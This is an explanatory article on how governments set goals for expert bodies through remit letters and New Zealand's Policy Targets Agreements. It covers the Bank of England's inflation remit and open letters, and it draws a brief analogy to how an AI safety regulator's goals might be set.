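# Remit letters and policy targets agreements: how governments set goals for expert bodies, and what one for an AI safety regulator would say

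## What are remit letters and policy targets agreements?

A remit letter is a public letter in which a government minister tells an expert body what target to pursue under its statute, leaving the experts to choose how to meet it. A policy targets agreement was New Zealand's version between 1990 and 2019, signed by both the Minister of Finance and the Governor of the country's central bank. Governments developed both documents for monetary policy, which is a central bank's steering of interest rates and money.

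In Britain, for example, John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), wrote to Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, on 28 October 2026 and re-confirmed "the inflation target as 2 per cent", according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026). He did not tell Bailey what interest rate to set. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), a panel of nine, chose the rate at a meeting that ended a week later. Eight members voted to raise it by a quarter of a percentage point, to 4%, and the ninth wanted 4.25%, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

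The nine committee members disagreed about the interest rate, but none of them could vote for an inflation target of 3%. Healey had no vote on the rate, and neither does the Treasury representative who sits with the committee. The Chancellor has some influence beyond the letter because he also appoints the committee's four external members.

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise, usually measured over a year. The consumer price index (CPI) tracks the cost of a basket of typical household purchases, so a 12-month rise of 2% means that a basket which cost £100 a year ago now costs £102. The policy interest rate, called Bank Rate in Britain, is the rate a central bank sets for its dealings with commercial banks. It affects the interest rates on mortgages, business loans and savings accounts. When the committee raises it, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less,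 and sellers find it harder to put up their prices. Lower spending also reduces output and jobs for a while, so setting the rate takes judgement as well as arithmetic. In September 2026 British inflation stood at 3.5%, and the Bank expected higher energy prices to push it to around 5% by the middle of 2027. The committee was raising the rate while expecting inflation to move further from 2% before it came back.

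### Statute, target and instruments

Healey could write his letter only because an Act of Parliament required it. The Act and the letter together limited what the committee could vote on. Different people therefore control each of the three layers of the arrangement: the Act, the letter and the committee's votes.

The statutory objective is the broad goal that a legislature writes into law. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank must maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. Growth and employment are a secondary objective, which the Bank must support only as far as price stability allows. Parliament put no number in the Act and left the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, to define price stability. The Treasury must do so at least once in every 12-month period beginning on 1 June,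 according to its *HMT monetary policy remit*.

The target is the specific aim, usually a number, that makes the statutory objective usable. Rachel Reeves carried out the Treasury's duty as Chancellor two years before Healey did. Her *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (2024) also defined price stability as a 12-month rise of 2% in the CPI, and it described the government's economic policy so that the Bank would know what its secondary objective required.

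Instruments are the tools the expert body controls. The MPC began in 1997 with the interest rate alone. Since 2009 it has also used quantitative easing, the purchase of bonds with newly created money, and it has since reversed some of those purchases, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) describes. In other fields an instrument might be a rule on how much capital a bank must hold, or a condition in an operating licence.

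Alan Taylor, a member of the MPC, described the same chain in *Getting the right directions* (March 2026), in which the law sets price stability as the goal, the government conveys it each year through the remit, and the committee is accountable for carrying it out.

The layers matter most to someone who wants a change. A critic who thinks a 4% interest rate is too high has to persuade a majority of the MPC. Someone who thinks the 2% inflation target is too low has to persuade the Chancellor, who can change it with a letter. Someone who thinks the Bank should give jobs as much weight as prices needs an amendment to the Act, since neither the Chancellor nor the committee can change the order of the two objectives.

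### Goal independence and instrument independence

People commonly call the Bank of England "independent", which obscures the division just described. Specialists now use terms from *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), by the MIT economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer. A central bank has goal independence if it chooses what monetary policy should ultimately achieve. It could decide, for instance, that steady output matters more than steady prices, and act on that view. A central bank has instrument independence if it chooses how to pursue its goals, whoever set them. British officials usually call this "operational independence".

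A central bank can lack independence over both its goal and its methods. Debelle and Fischer gave the example of a central bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate. It would have no say over the goal and almost none over the method, although they conceded in a footnote that its staff would still face technical decisions about how to hit the figure. Britain was close to this position when they wrote. The government had a published inflation target from 1992, but the Chancellor also decided interest rates until 1997, so the Bank of England had neither kind of independence.

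The distinction also cleared up a confusion in the research of the time. Most indices of central bank independence gave a bank a higher score the more its statute prioritized protecting the value of the currency, so a bank with a narrow order from the legislature looked more independent than one free to choose its own goals. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the narrow order takes away goal independence, and it may or may not come with freedom over instruments.

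Debelle and Fischer argued that a central bank should have instrument independence but not goal independence, and should answer to elected representatives for its results. Their main reason was that fighting inflation reduces output and employment, and someone has to decide how much of that loss to accept. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, knew by 1991 that inflation was rising. It could have prevented part of the rise by pushing short-term interest rates to about 15%, but output would have fallen further. It chose a more gradual course. In the autumn of 1993, with Germany in recession, it declined to cut rates quickly, which slowed the recovery. Economists can estimate the consequences of each course, but expertise alone does not settle how many jobs are worth losing to lower inflation by a point. Debelle and Fischer also thought that a bank isolated from political pressure would tend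 to put too much weight on inflation.

They acknowledged a gap in this part of their argument. When they compared industrialised countries, they found no sign that low inflation under more independent central banks came with slower or more erratic growth. They based the trade-off instead on economic theory and on a comparison of German and American recessions, in which Germany had generally lost more output for each point of inflation it removed.

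They also looked for the two kinds of independence in data on 17 industrialised countries. They used a legal requirement that the central bank pursue monetary stability as a proxy for the absence of goal independence, and measured instrument independence with an index of the bank's freedom to set its own lending rate and to refuse to finance the government. In a regression containing both, the legal requirement was associated with inflation 2.28 percentage points lower, and each extra point on the index with inflation 1.02 points lower. The standard errors were 1.61 and 0.55, so both estimates are uncertain. The legal requirement is also a loose proxy, because a bank's statute can require price stability whether the minister or the bank chooses the numerical target, and the regression does not distinguish between these cases. It therefore offers some support for a clear mandate but little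 evidence about who should set the target.

Debelle, then Deputy Governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, returned to the subject in September 2017 at a London conference on twenty years of Bank of England independence. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, he argued that the distinction between goals and means had held up well, and gave Britain as a prime example. There, the political process sets the goal, and the bank decides how to pursue it and accounts for what it does. He acknowledged that the economic case for independence rested mostly on assertion, since nobody can observe what would have happened under less independent central banks. The line between goals and means is also less clear in practice than in the definitions, most obviously when a committee decides how quickly to bring inflation back to target.

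### Who picks the number in four central banks

The four central banks in the table below all have instrument independence, meaning they choose their own interest rates. They differ in who sets a numerical target based on the statute.

| Central bank | Main goals in law | Who sets the inflation target |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Price stability | The Minister of Finance; jointly with the Governor until 2019 |
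| Bank of England | Price stability, then support for government economic policy | The Chancellor |
| US Federal Reserve | Maximum employment, stable prices, moderate long-term interest rates | The Federal Reserve's own rate-setting committee |
| European Central Bank | Price stability, then support for general economic policies in the EU | The bank's own Governing Council |

Debelle and Fischer used New Zealand as their model of a central bank with instrument independence only. They described its goals as a contract with the government, which is apt because the Governor had to agree to the terms. The Governor could refuse to sign, and so had some say over the target, even if the government had more power. The British Chancellor can set the Bank of England's target without anyone else's agreement, so on paper the Bank has had less influence over its target than the Reserve Bank of New Zealand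 had under the agreements.

The Federal Reserve is at the other end. In 1994 Debelle and Fischer judged that its vague mandate gave it "considerable goal independence", and Congress has not made the mandate more precise since. In January 2012 the Fed's rate-setting committee announced that it took stable prices to mean 2% inflation, and it chose the price index itself. The mandate does not rank employment and prices, so the committee also has to weigh one against the other.

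The European Central Bank is an intermediate case because it can define its goal but not replace it. Its Governing Council first put a number on price stability in 1998, defining it as inflation below 2%, and moved to a target of 2% in 2021. No minister approved either figure. But the bank's governing treaty places price stability above its other aims, so the Council could not decide to put jobs first.

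Britain is unusual in setting its central bank's remit every year. The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the framework in September 2026, and the Bank of England told it that many other countries let the central bank set the target, alone or with the government, and review remits perhaps every five years. Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) also reported the Bank's view that the choice of framework is up to ministers and Parliament.

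Sources differ on when New Zealand adopted its inflation target. Like the later British Act, the Reserve Bank Act that New Zealand's parliament passed in 1989 made price stability the goal and contained no inflation figure. The figure came with the first Policy Targets Agreement, which the minister and the Governor signed on 2 March 1990. Accounts that date the target to 1989 are therefore using the date of the Act. Debelle's speech dates the first formal target to 1992, possibly because the first agreement required the Reserve Bank to reach its target range by the end of that year.

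### Beyond central banks

Debelle observed that central banks share this arrangement with many other areas of government, where politicians set the goals of a policy and unelected public servants decide how to carry it out. Monetary policy differs mainly in that the instruction is public, short and numerical, so outsiders can check the result against it.

These documents are relevant to people who design AI regulators because their problem divides in a similar way. How much risk of serious harm a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI is a question of values, which engineers have no better claim to answer than other citizens. Keeping the risk within that limit, by testing systems before release or attaching conditions to a licence, is largely a technical problem.

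## How did New Zealand's Policy Targets Agreement work?

Before 1990 New Zealand's ministers ran monetary policy, and the Reserve Bank carried out their decisions. McDermott and Williams's *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (2018) reports that annual inflation ran at around 10 to 15% from the early 1970s, well above rates in the country's main trading partners. Governments tightened policy several times, then reversed course once output and jobs began to suffer. Many in government also believed that most inflation came from wage bargaining and other rising costs rather than from monetary policy. In 1982 Robert Muldoon's government froze wages and prices. Inflation fell during the freeze but was in the high teens by 1985.

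Two years after New Zealand's Labour government took office in 1984, its Minister of Finance, Roger Douglas, asked officials how to stop politicians from using monetary policy for short-term ends. *Mr Sherwin discusses the origins of New Zealand’s inflation targeting regime* (Sherwin, 1999) is an insider's account of what followed, by a Deputy Governor of the Reserve Bank. The officials recommended some operational independence for the Bank, modelled on a wider reform of the public sector. That reform gave the heads of government agencies the freedom to manage them and in return made them answerable for "outputs", the measurable goods or services that their agencies had contracted to deliver.

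A central bank's output is hard to define. Officials considered using the monetary base (roughly, the cash in circulation plus commercial banks' deposits at the central bank), but could find no stable relationship between the base and prices. They decided instead to hold the Bank to account for inflation and to write the goal into the Governor's employment contract, which became the Policy Targets Agreement. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2000) later said that its system owed more to the Harvard Business School than to the Chicago monetarists, economists who wanted central banks to control the growth of the money supply.

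The inflation target came from a television interview on 1 April 1988, in which Douglas announced that policy would aim for zero, or zero to 1%, within a couple of years. Inflation had fallen a long way, and he worried that employers, unions and financial markets expected it to settle at 5 to 7%. He had not consulted the Reserve Bank or, apparently, his colleagues in Parliament. Over the next few weeks officials turned his remark into a range of 0 to 2%. They regarded a small positive figure as consistent with stable prices because of flaws in how statisticians built the price index.

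### What the 1989 Act required

Section 8 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* gave monetary policy a single economic objective, "stability in the general level of prices". Ten of the 23 submissions to the parliamentary committee that examined the bill had objected to this, and most of the objectors wanted the law to mention output or jobs as well. The committee replied that monetary policy could achieve only one objective in the end. No member voted against the bill, although Sherwin notes that Muldoon, who was certain to oppose it, was in hospital. In a 2002 speech on the Reserve Bank's website, Don Brash, who was Governor when the Act was passed, argued that both main parties could accept an independent central bank partly because elected politicians kept a public say in its goal.

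Under section 9, the Minister of Finance had to fix policy targets for a Governor's five-year term "in agreement with that person" before appointing or reappointing them. The Minister then had to publish the targets and lay a copy before Parliament. McDermott and Williams point out that the Minister and Governor could have chosen a target for nominal GDP, the total money value of the country's output, instead of one for inflation, if it was consistent with stable prices. The Governor had a personal duty to keep the Bank's actions in line with the targets. At least every six months, the Bank had to publish a policy statement explaining how it planned to meet the targets and reviewing its recent policy.

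Section 12 gave the government an override power. On the Minister's advice, the Governor-General could issue an Order in Council, a formal decision of the executive, directing the Bank to pursue a different economic objective for up to 12 months, and the period could be extended. The existing targets then lapsed, and the Minister and the Governor had 30 days to agree new ones. The Minister had to publish the order and lay it before Parliament. The power was meant for emergencies such as war, and no government had used it by 2018, according to McDermott and Williams.

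Ministers also kept the power to direct the Bank to buy or sell foreign currency to influence the exchange rate. They could have used this to get around the targets, because a lower exchange rate makes imports more expensive. Under the Act, if a direction would make the targets unattainable, the Governor could notify the Minister in writing, which released the Bank from the targets and gave the Governor and Minister a month to set new ones. The Governor could also refuse a direction that conflicted with price stability itself, unless the government issued an order under section 12.

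### The agreement of 2 March 1990

Brash had been Governor since 1988, so the Act gave him and the Minister 30 days from 1 February 1990, when it took effect, to agree the first targets. He and David Caygill, by then the Minister of Finance, signed a day before the deadline. The text takes up parts of two pages in the New Zealand Gazette, the government's official journal, and most of it is in *Education and Finance Notices* (1990). The agreement has four headings: inflation targets, measurement, variations and implementation.

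Under the first heading, the Bank had to aim for price stability, defined as annual inflation of 0 to 2%, by the year ending December 1992. Inflation then had to stay in that range until Brash's term ended on 31 August 1993, and conditions at that date had to be consistent with stable prices afterwards. Without this last requirement, a Governor near the end of a term could have met the target in ways that left a successor with rising inflation. The Bank also had to bring inflation down steadily on the way to 1992, not counting the direct effect of the July 1989 rise in the goods and services tax (GST), a general sales tax.

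Each policy statement had to include a projected path for inflation over the following five years. Changes in interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on prices, so a projection lets outsiders judge current policy before that effect is visible. The first statements were very light on specific forecasts, according to Michael Reddell, a former Reserve Bank official who has posted the full set in Croaking Cassandra's *MPSs & Economic Forecasts from early-mid 90s*.

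Caygill and Brash acknowledged under the second heading that the CPI was "not an entirely suitable measure" of what households paid for the things they consumed. Unusually among rich countries, New Zealand included both the purchase price of homes and the cost of mortgages in its index. When the Bank raised interest rates to reduce inflation, mortgage payments went up, and so did measured inflation. They kept the CPI as the target measure for practical reasons, but the agreement required the Bank to build an alternative index that replaced these housing costs with an estimate of what homes would cost to rent. The Bank had to publish it every quarter and make sure that reputable outsiders could verify the calculation. Without that check, the Bank would have been assessing its own performance. By 1999, Sherwin was referring to the index's "demise".

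The final heading, which continues in the New Zealand Gazette's *Legislative and Judicial Notices* (1990), covered implementation. The Bank had to tell the Minister if its actions might seriously harm the financial system, and the two could then review the targets. If the actions of anyone else, explicitly including the government, threatened the targets, the Bank had to consult them and try to persuade them to act differently. It therefore had a duty to argue with ministers over a budget it considered inflationary. The targets also rested on the assumption that commercial banks would keep settling payments with one another in the same way, since the Bank influenced interest rates through the cash it supplied for settlement. If that system changed and made policy harder to carry out, the Bank and the Minister could set new targets.

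Caygill and Brash did not specify an interest rate or any other instrument. The Bank first set an official interest rate in early 1999, when it stopped targeting the quantity of settlement cash.

### Events that reopened the target

A central bank cannot control some price rises, at least in the short run. The agreement listed these in advance and set out how the Minister and the Governor would respond to each.

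| Event | Threshold | What a new target could allow for |
|---|---|---|
| The CPI and the Bank's alternative index diverge | At least half a percentage point in annual inflation | Flaws in the CPI, if the Governor chose to renegotiate |
| GST changes | Any change with a direct effect on inflation in 1992 or 1993 | The direct effect on prices |
| Other indirect taxes change | In general, half a percentage point on the price level within a year | The direct effect on prices |
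| Export or import prices change (a "terms of trade" shock) | A "significant" direct effect on inflation in 1992 or 1993 | Some or all of the direct effect |
| A crisis occurs, such as a natural disaster or a livestock disease | A "significant" effect on the price level | Some or all of the direct effect |

The livestock clause reflects an economy that depended heavily on farming. The thresholds for taxes and for the index gap were fairly exact, but "significant" left a good deal to judgement. The Bank mostly made that judgement, estimating the size of each effect and reporting it to the Minister in writing. The Minister and the Governor then normally had 30 days to agree new targets. A Governor who wanted an easier target would have had some reason to estimate high, but could not change the target without the Minister's consent.

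These clauses had little chance to work, because a new government replaced the agreement in December 1990. From then on, instead of having to renegotiate after each shock, the Bank calculated how much the shock had added to inflation and published an explanation. This was quicker, but it removed the Minister's check on the Bank's calculations. McDermott and Williams say that the Bank found it increasingly difficult to decide what to leave out, and that people could accuse it of adjusting the figures to meet its target, although few did.

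The agreement did not, however, allow a higher target for increases in wages or profit margins that were "inconsistent with these targets", and the Bank would not accommodate them. Caygill and Brash gave no reason in the text, but recent history suggests one. For years unions and employers had agreed to large pay rises, expecting the government to let prices follow. If a large settlement could raise the target, both sides would have less reason to hold back, and the settlement would cause the inflation they expected. Unlike the world price of oil, these wages and prices were set within New Zealand, by unions and firms that could take the 2% ceiling into account.

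Tax is a harder case because the government itself sets the rate. But without the tax clause, a minister could have put the Governor in breach of the target by raising GST.

### A sales tax rise, worked through

Suppose the price index is 100 at the end of 1991 and inflation is running at 1.5%. Early in 1992, Parliament raises GST enough to add one point to the index. By December the index has reached 102.5, so annual inflation is 2.5%, above the 2% ceiling.

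If the target stayed the same, the Bank would have to slow all other price rises from 1.5% to 1% to offset the tax, which would reduce output and jobs somewhat. Under the agreement, it would instead send the Minister its estimate that the tax would add one percentage point to inflation. Within 30 days the two would set new targets, perhaps 1 to 3% for 1992, and inflation of 2.5% would fall within that range.

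The tax rate does not change in 1993. If other prices again rise by 1.5%, the index goes from 102.5 to about 104, and annual inflation returns to 1.5% with no further action. Prices are permanently about one point higher than they would have been without the tax. The agreement allowed for this direct effect, so the Bank did not have to reverse it.

Now suppose that workers win an extra 1% in pay to make up for the tax, and that firms pass on the whole cost. The index would rise by 2.5% in 1993, to about 105.1. Economists call this a second-round effect, and the agreement did not allow the Bank to accommodate it. The 1993 target would still be 0 to 2%, so the Bank would have to keep monetary policy tight enough to stop firms from raising prices that much. Otherwise workers could make the same claim again in 1994, and a single tax rise would lead to a lasting increase in inflation.

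### What the Governor's signature added

Under section 9 the Minister and the Governor could change the targets at any time, but only by agreement, whereas a minister who sets a target by instruction can change it alone. A minister who wanted a looser target halfway through a Governor's term had to persuade the Governor or use the section 12 override in full view of Parliament. The Governor could refuse with some safety, because failure to agree was a ground for dismissal in only three cases: the first targets in 1990, targets for an override period, and the targets that followed an override period.

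Before an appointment, the Minister was in a stronger position. The Minister could appoint only someone the Bank's board had recommended, but a candidate who rejected the proposed target would not get the job. Reddell, in Croaking Cassandra's *Consulting on the Remit*, called the system strange because it treated an unelected candidate, who might know little about monetary policy, as almost the Minister's equal. He added that candidates generally wanted the post and respected election results, so ministers had more say. New governments did tend to obtain new agreements without waiting for the Governor's term to end, so the signature protected the target less in practice than it did formally.

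The agreement also made the Governor personally responsible for meeting the target. The Minister could have the Governor removed if the Governor's performance in ensuring the Bank met its targets had been "inadequate". The Bank's board reviewed that performance continuously and could recommend dismissal, but the Minister did not need its recommendation. Brash, quoted by McDermott and Williams, recalled asking the minister in charge of the bill why the agreement would be with the Governor and not the Bank. The minister answered that the government could not fire the whole Bank, "But we sure as hell can fire you!" In a 2001 speech on the Reserve Bank's website, Brash explained that the Act's designers had rejected a committee because they feared that shared responsibility would weaken the resolve to put price stability first.

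A Governor who had signed the agreement could hardly complain later that the target was impossible. Missing the target did not lead to automatic dismissal, because the test was the Governor's performance and not the inflation figure alone. Inflation went above the 2% ceiling in June 1995, but Brash stayed in office until 2002.

The personal stake may have made policy worse in one respect. Sherwin thought that treating the edges of the range as hard limits had encouraged the Bank to seek very precise measures of underlying inflation, and perhaps to look less far ahead. The Bank gave more weight to the exchange rate, which affects import prices quickly, because it was trying to keep each year's inflation within the range. By 1999 the Bank was aiming for the middle of the range a year or two ahead, and it accepted that inflation might go outside the limits more often.

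### The Remit and the Charter

New Zealand gave up the agreement in 2019. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* transferred the Governor's decisions to a Monetary Policy Committee and had the Minister of Finance issue the committee a Remit. Grant Robertson, the minister responsible, reasoned that once a whole committee made the decisions, the Governor alone should not agree the targets. He could have had the whole committee sign the agreement, but he chose to have the Minister set the targets.

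A Remit sets "operational objectives", which can include targets, definitions and a way to weigh one economic objective against another. The Act had just given the committee a second objective, employment, which Parliament has since removed. The Minister must consider the Bank's advice before issuing a Remit but does not have to follow it. Robertson expected that publishing this advice would restrain ministers, so public argument replaced the Governor's veto as the main check on them. Reddell thought the new system was better because it made clear that an elected minister chose the target. He also noted that a minister changing the Remit had to consult the Bank but not the committee that would carry it out.

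Robertson and the Governor, Adrian Orr, agreed the first Remit as a transitional step. The New Zealand Government's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* (2021) replaced it from 1 March 2021. This order needed the Minister's recommendation but not the Governor's consent. Ministers also no longer had to negotiate new targets with the Governor when they used the override, because an order suspending the normal objectives now had to contain a replacement Remit.

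Rules about explanation and conduct went into a separate Charter, which the Minister and the committee agree. Because the Charter is separate, a minister can change the target without reopening the rules on reporting. The 2018 Act required at least four monetary policy reports a year and a longer review at least every five years, and the Charter can add to both. Under the first Charter, members were expected to seek consensus but could give their own views of the economy in public if they told their colleagues beforehand what they would say. Reddell welcomed that freedom but feared that seeking consensus would discourage the outside members, who were outnumbered by Bank staff, from disagreeing with the Governor.

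The 2018 Act also repealed the grounds for dismissing a Governor for poor performance against the targets or for failing to agree new ones. Instead, the Bank's board was to review the work of the committee and each of its members.

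## How does the Chancellor's remit letter to the Bank of England work?

New Zealand's parliament passed a law before the Minister and the Governor signed anything, whereas Britain began with an announcement. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point to 6.25% and said that the Bank of England would set them from then on. The Monetary Policy Committee first met the following month. Its freedom depended on Brown's word for about a year, until the Bank of England Act 1998 came into force on 1 June 1998 and gave the arrangement a legal basis.

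Brown kept control of the target and had to choose its design. The Economics Observatory, a website where academic economists explain policy questions, describes the design as a point target of around 2% that treats misses in either direction alike, with a public letter of explanation when inflation strays too far. John Healey's letter of 28 October 2026 has all of these features. Brown's target differed only in its figure, 2.5%, and its price index.

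### What the Act leaves to the letter

The Act ranks price stability above support for the government's economic policy, but it lets Chancellors define both. It sets no upper or lower limit on the inflation target and does not require the target to be a number. The Treasury could define price stability as 4% inflation simply by publishing the new definition and laying a copy before Parliament.

The Act establishes the committee, sets its voting rules and requires it to publish regular reports. A Chancellor cannot change these through the remit letter, for example to add a member or give themselves a vote.

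The yearly duty applies to 12-month periods that begin on 1 June, so a Chancellor could leave almost two years between letters by writing on the first day of one period and the last day of the next. In practice the letters go out every autumn. Rachel Reeves sent one on 14 November 2024, and HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) dates the next to 26 November 2025, the day of that year's Budget. Most letters leave the target unchanged. Reeves kept it at 2% in 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, and Healey did the same a year later.

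The Act also gives the Treasury a reserve power, Britain's version of the override, to direct the Bank on monetary policy if it judges that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must consult the Governor first. Its order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

### The target in Healey's letter

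When Healey wrote his remit letter, war in the Middle East had raised energy prices and inflation was above 3%. He told the committee to treat the 2% target as symmetric and as applying at all times, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026).

Under a symmetric target, the committee must take inflation of 1% as seriously as inflation of 3%. Without that instruction, a cautious committee could treat 2% as a ceiling and keep inflation safely below it, causing some loss of output and jobs. The European Central Bank's definition of price stability had this weakness until 2021, because it covered any inflation rate below 2%.

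"At all times" means the committee cannot set the target aside during a recession or a financial crisis. It cannot mean that inflation must be 2% every month, because no central bank could achieve that. Interest rates work slowly, so by the time the committee sees a high inflation figure, it is too late to change it. Healey therefore described the target as forward-looking. The committee sets today's interest rate according to where it expects inflation to be in a few years.

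He said the purpose was to keep inflation expectations "firmly anchored in the medium term". Expectations matter because they are partly self-fulfilling. A firm that expects prices in general to rise by 5% rather than 2% will plan larger increases in its own prices and pay offers, and the committee will then need higher interest rates to bring inflation down.

Healey left the committee to decide how quickly inflation should return to 2%, and it has to defend its choice in public.

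### Temporary misses

The British remit covers shocks with a general clause, whereas New Zealand's first agreement listed the events that could reopen the target. Healey accepted that shocks will sometimes push inflation away from 2%, and that the committee may allow this temporarily if the alternative is "undesirable volatility in output".

An invented example shows what the clause is for. Suppose energy makes up 6% of household spending and its price jumps by 25%, while other prices rise by 2%. The energy rise adds 1.5 percentage points to inflation, taking it to about 3.4%. To keep inflation at 2%, the committee would have to raise interest rates enough to hold the increase in all other prices to about 0.5%, which would mean a sharp fall in spending. The higher rates would have their full effect about a year later, just as the jump in energy prices dropped out of the 12-month comparison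 and inflation was falling anyway. The committee would probably push inflation below 2% and put people out of work.

The Bank made a similar case in evidence to the Treasury Committee, which published it on 2 December 2026. Financial News reported that the Bank argued that offsetting an energy shock immediately would do little about the cause of the higher prices. The Bank sees its task as stopping a temporary rise in inflation from becoming a lasting one, which could happen through pay claims, for instance.

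Reeves had included two related provisions in her 2024 remit. The first let the MPC allow inflation to deviate from 2% for a while if keeping it there would worsen risks to the whole financial system. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that guards against such risks, was to use its own tools first. The second provision covered exceptionally large or long-lasting shocks. Reeves acknowledged that these would force the MPC into a harder choice between returning inflation to 2% quickly and protecting output, but she did not tell it how to choose.

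The general clause lets the committee decide whether a price rise counts as a shock and how long "temporarily" can last. In return, Reeves required the committee to explain its reasoning in its ordinary communications, including how it had traded off inflation against output, even when inflation had not moved far enough from the target to require a letter.

### The secondary objective

The Chancellor also specifies the economic policy the Bank must support. Reeves defined it in 2024 as restoring "broad-based and resilient growth built on strong and secure foundations". The same aim was in force in March 2026, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would expand the Bank's remit to include growth. Livermore (2026), in *Bank of England*, replied for the Treasury that there were no plans to change the remit and that the MPC already had to support growth once it had secured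 price stability. Healey emphasises where growth happens. His letter to the FPC, dated the same day as his MPC letter, committed the government to "good growth in every postcode" (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026).

The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) can probably do little about differences between regions, because Bank Rate is the same in Cornwall as in London. Reeves's remit raised the same difficulty. Her account of the government's strategy included industrial policy, the transition to net zero carbon emissions and the competitiveness of the financial services industry, and the MPC has no tools aimed at any of these. It can contribute mainly by keeping the economy stable.

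The secondary objective matters most when the committee could return inflation to 2% in more than one way. If doing so more slowly would lead to fewer job losses, the objective is a reason to go more slowly. It does not let the committee accept permanently higher inflation in exchange for growth. But the committee must already consider output under the clause on shocks, so the secondary objective may have little effect on what members do.

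### Instruments and the Treasury's seat

Most of the remit concerns goals, but one part deals with instruments. Central banks cannot cut interest rates much below zero, because savers would withdraw their money and hold cash. Economists call the lowest workable rate the effective lower bound. When Bank Rate is close to this bound, the committee may use unconventional instruments it judges necessary, such as quantitative easing, and may later reverse them. Healey confirmed this permission. He also said that the Asset Purchase Facility, the Bank's vehicle for holding the bonds it has bought, would stay in place through the 2027–28 financial year and for as long as necessary. The Treasury has a part in authorising those purchases, so the division between setting goals and choosing means is not complete.

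Reeves had gone into more detail in 2024, when she left forward guidance (public hints about the future path of interest rates) entirely to the committee. But she expected the committee to work out governance arrangements with the government for unconventional instruments that steer credit towards particular markets or expose the Bank to borrowers who may not repay. The Bank and the Treasury had done this for lending schemes in 2012, 2016 and 2020.

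The Treasury's non-voting representative can speak at the committee's meetings, which gives the Treasury a chance to influence the discussion. The representative also briefs members on the government's tax and spending plans and keeps the Chancellor informed about monetary policy. The Bank publishes how each member voted, so outsiders know who was responsible for a decision, but not how much the representative's remarks affected it.

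The committee answers to the government for the remit, and the Bank answers to Parliament through reports and hearings. Reeves's remit also gave the Bank's Court, its board of directors, the job of reviewing the committee's performance and procedures.

### The open letter

The open letter is the best-known part of the framework, but the Act does not mention it. Chancellors have instead required it in every remit since 1997, as HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* explains. A Chancellor who found the letters embarrassing could therefore drop the requirement from the next remit without going to Parliament.

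The Governor must write if inflation is more than one percentage point from the 2% target in either direction. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the CPI, publishes inflation to one decimal place, so the Governor must write when the figure is 3.1% or higher, or 0.9% or lower. Reeves was explicit that these thresholds only mark the points at which she expected an explanation. The range from 1 to 3% is therefore not a target range, and the committee should still be correcting inflation of 2.9%.

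The Governor must publish the letter alongside the minutes of the next MPC meeting. If the ONS releases the figure after a meeting has begun but before the minutes are out, the deadline is seven days after the release. HM Treasury allows this wait so that the committee has time to agree on a strategy, which the Governor can then report along with the missed target. If inflation is still more than one percentage point from the target after three months, the Governor must write again.

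In August 2026 inflation was 3.1%, the smallest overshoot that requires a letter. Bailey's letter to Healey and Healey's reply are both dated 17 September, the day the committee announced its next decision. It kept interest rates unchanged (Bank of England, *Bank rate maintained at 3.75%*, 2026). The remit requires the Governor to explain the committee's policy, and he can explain that the committee thinks it best to wait.

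Each letter must cover five points:

- the outlook for inflation and why it has moved away from target
- what the committee is doing about it
- how long the committee thinks the return to target should take
- how it has weighed inflation against swings in output
- how its approach meets the government's objectives for monetary policy

The middle three are choices that the remit leaves to the committee, and the letter is partly a way to get them in writing. Reeves wrote in 2024 that in her reply to such a letter she would confirm whether the committee had struck "an appropriate balance". A Chancellor who thought the committee was moving too slowly or too fast could therefore say so in public without changing the target.

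Recent replies suggest that Chancellors seldom use them to challenge the Bank. In HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), the reply of 30 April 2026, the Chancellor acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would dip to 3.1% in the second quarter and return to 3.3% in the third because of energy costs. The Chancellor had received Bailey's letter the same day. Such quick replies suggest that the Treasury knows what to expect from the Bank's letters and that officials settle most of the wording in advance.

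### How often the letters come

In 1998 Charles Bean, an economist who later joined the Bank, estimated that inflation would be more than one percentage point from target perhaps 40 to 60% of the time, a figure the Bank recalled in its evidence to the Treasury Committee. If inflation follows a bell curve centred on the target, his estimate implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. On any bell curve, 40% of outcomes lie more than 0.84 standard deviations from the centre, and one point divided by 0.84 is about 1.2. The same calculation for 60% gives the higher figure.

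Inflation turned out to be far steadier than Bean's estimate implied. The first open letter came only after ten years, in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1%. Bean could not have known that the decade would be unusually calm in most rich countries. That calm makes it hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the new framework.

Letters have become common since then. Bailey sent at least five between June 2025 and September 2026, when the Treasury Committee noted that inflation had been above target for most of the previous five years.

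| Date of letter | Inflation figure behind it | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2025 | 3.5% in April | 1.5 points |
| 18 September 2025 | 3.8% in August | 1.8 points |
| 18 December 2025 | 3.6% in October | 1.6 points |
| 30 April 2026 | 3.3% in March | 1.3 points |
| 17 September 2026 | 3.1% in August | 1.1 points |

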